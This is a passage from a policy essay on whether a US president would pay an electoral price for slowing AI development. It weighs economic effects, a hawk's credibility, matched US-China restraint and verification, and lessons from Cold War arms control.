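Nincic and Hinckley estimated that the economy counted about twice as much as foreign policy in a president's overall approval. If voters still weigh the two roughly this way, the slowdown's effect on jobs and prices would matter more than the argument about China.

That effect could go in either direction. AI companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips, and some of this spending would stop. As a made-up example, suppose AI investment is 2 percent of national output, half of it goes on imports, and a slowdown cuts it by a quarter. The direct loss is then

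2 × ½ × ¼ = 0.25 percent of output

A loss of that size would be noticeable but would not cause a recession by itself. A fall in the share prices of AI companies could make it much worse, because people who feel poorer spend less. But businesses could keep using existing models during a pause in developing new ones, and would still need data centres to run them.

Some voters, including many who resent data centres, would benefit from a slowdown or believe they had. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan who wanted to ban superintelligence, explicitly linked AI to jobs and the cost of living. A president who slowed AI would presumably make the same link.

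Slowing AI should therefore do the president little electoral harm if employment and incomes hold up, while a recession should hurt the president even if China gains nothing. This prediction would be wrong if a president slowed AI in a healthy economy and still lost heavily among voters who thought the economy was doing well. If those losses were concentrated among voters who wanted a tougher policy towards China, that would be particularly strong evidence that voters had punished restraint.

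### A hawk could slow AI at a lower cost

Nixon won in a landslide in 1972 after visiting China and signing an arms agreement with Moscow. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, a hawk lost about a third as much approval as a dove for the same conciliatory act. A president known for being tough on China should therefore be able to slow AI at less political risk than one known for favouring compromise.

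Trump is the obvious example, although he opposes a slowdown. The June order on Anthropic's models restricted an American company, but did so by keeping foreigners away from American technology. His administration tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November. The two leaders then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Democrat could copy this combination. The Sanders-Casar bill already includes export controls, and Kreps and colleagues' work suggests that a dove would need to offer hawkish senators something similar. Such an offer might win over senators without changing the president's public image, since many voters never noticed Carter's military build-up.

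The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so if he changed his mind and slowed AI, any penalty at the polls would fall on the next Republican candidate. Eisenhower left Nixon in a similar position in 1960. Trump's successor as candidate might not share his reputation for toughness, and could not easily repudiate the slowdown or claim much credit for it.

This prediction depends on voters seeing AI as part of the contest with China. If they see a slowdown mainly as a rule for American companies, a reputation for toughness abroad should make little difference. Republican presidents might also find it easier than Democratic ones to slow AI simply because Democratic voters are more willing to accept slower development. An experiment could separate the effects of party and reputation by varying them independently for a hypothetical president, as Mattes and Weeks did.

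### Matched restraint would be safer than acting alone

If both countries slow equally, *c* equals *s* in the formula above and China never catches up. The president could also answer the charge of weakness by saying that China had accepted the same limits. The president should therefore lose fewer votes over a matched slowdown than over a unilateral one, although Mattes and Weeks's results suggest that a dove could still lose some.

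The United States and China have taken small steps. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). In November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither agreement delays more capable AI. At Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

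Voters would also have to believe that China was keeping its promise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is sceptical about Chinese compliance with treaties and argues that Beijing uses all the tools of state power to favour its own companies in technological competition. Suppose China was three months behind when both sides agreed to develop AI at half the normal American speed, and it secretly continued at three-quarters. It would catch up in a year. If both had agreed to stop completely and China secretly continued at half speed, inspectors would have only six months to detect the violation before China caught up.

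Researchers could test this prediction before any president slows AI. They could randomly assign people to read that an American slowdown was unilateral, that China had promised to match it, or that inspectors had confirmed China was doing so, and show half of them an opponent's attack as well. If the president lost the same amount of support in all three versions, an agreement would offer little political protection at home, whatever its effect on safety.

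### Fear of the penalty could end a slowdown early

Ford stopped using the word "détente" during the 1976 primaries. Carter asked the Senate to set aside SALT II, and Kennedy bought far more missiles than the White House thought necessary. All three had other reasons, but each also had cause to worry about looking weak. A president who slowed AI would probably face pressure to loosen the policy well before the next election, especially after a Chinese success.

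The president could also easily overestimate the danger. Blaming the Panama Canal treaties for the defeat of every senator who voted for them and then lost would exaggerate the penalty at least fourfold. Curi found that rival groups on AI policy spent more than $50 million through affiliated committees in nearly 50 races in 2026, but their advertisements largely avoided the subject. She expected each side to claim the victories and explain away the losses. A president could easily mistake wealthy donors' anger for voters' opinion.

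Abandoning the slowdown might not win back the votes the president feared losing. Reagan's strategists planned to use Carter's shift towards their position as proof that he was indecisive. A president who dropped a slowdown after a year would annoy its supporters and still have to answer for any ground lost to China.

A president who kept the policy for a full term despite poor strength ratings would be a clear exception to this pattern. To test whether the president's fear was exaggerated, researchers would need to compare the losses the president's pollsters predicted with the actual changes in a panel survey. If the president reversed the policy and support then recovered lastingly among people who wanted a tougher line, the president would have been right to worry.

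### Where the Cold War could mislead

These predictions may overstate the penalty, because the main danger in the Cold War came from the rival's weapons, and candidates could present building more weapons as protection. By contrast, many people fear AI built by their own country's companies. A disaster caused by an American system would count as a failure under performance voting, and voters might blame the government that had refused to slow down. The advocate of restraint could then accuse the president of leaving the country unsafe, as Kennedy and Reagan did.

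There are already signs of how that might happen. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. It also reports that the government's AI Security Institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged major safety laws unlikely before serious incidents occur. After such an incident, a president might slow AI in response to public demand, with far less risk than Carter took when he cancelled a bomber that few people had thought about.

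AI also affects people at work and through their electricity bills, which the missile balance never did. Voters may therefore judge it more from their own experience and less from what politicians tell them. That would make it harder for an opponent to portray the slowdown as surrender to China.

But the same directness could make the penalty larger than the Cold War record suggests. Eisenhower's restraint saved public money, whereas an AI slowdown would save taxpayers little and would cost investors and some workers income they were expecting. A country with the second-best AI also might not have anything like the protection that deterrence could give a country with fewer missiles. And a Chinese lead would be much easier to notice than a Soviet one. American businesses can download Chinese models, and if those became better than anything American companies were allowed to develop, many workers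 at those businesses would know it from using them, whereas Americans in 1960 had no way to try Soviet missiles for themselves.
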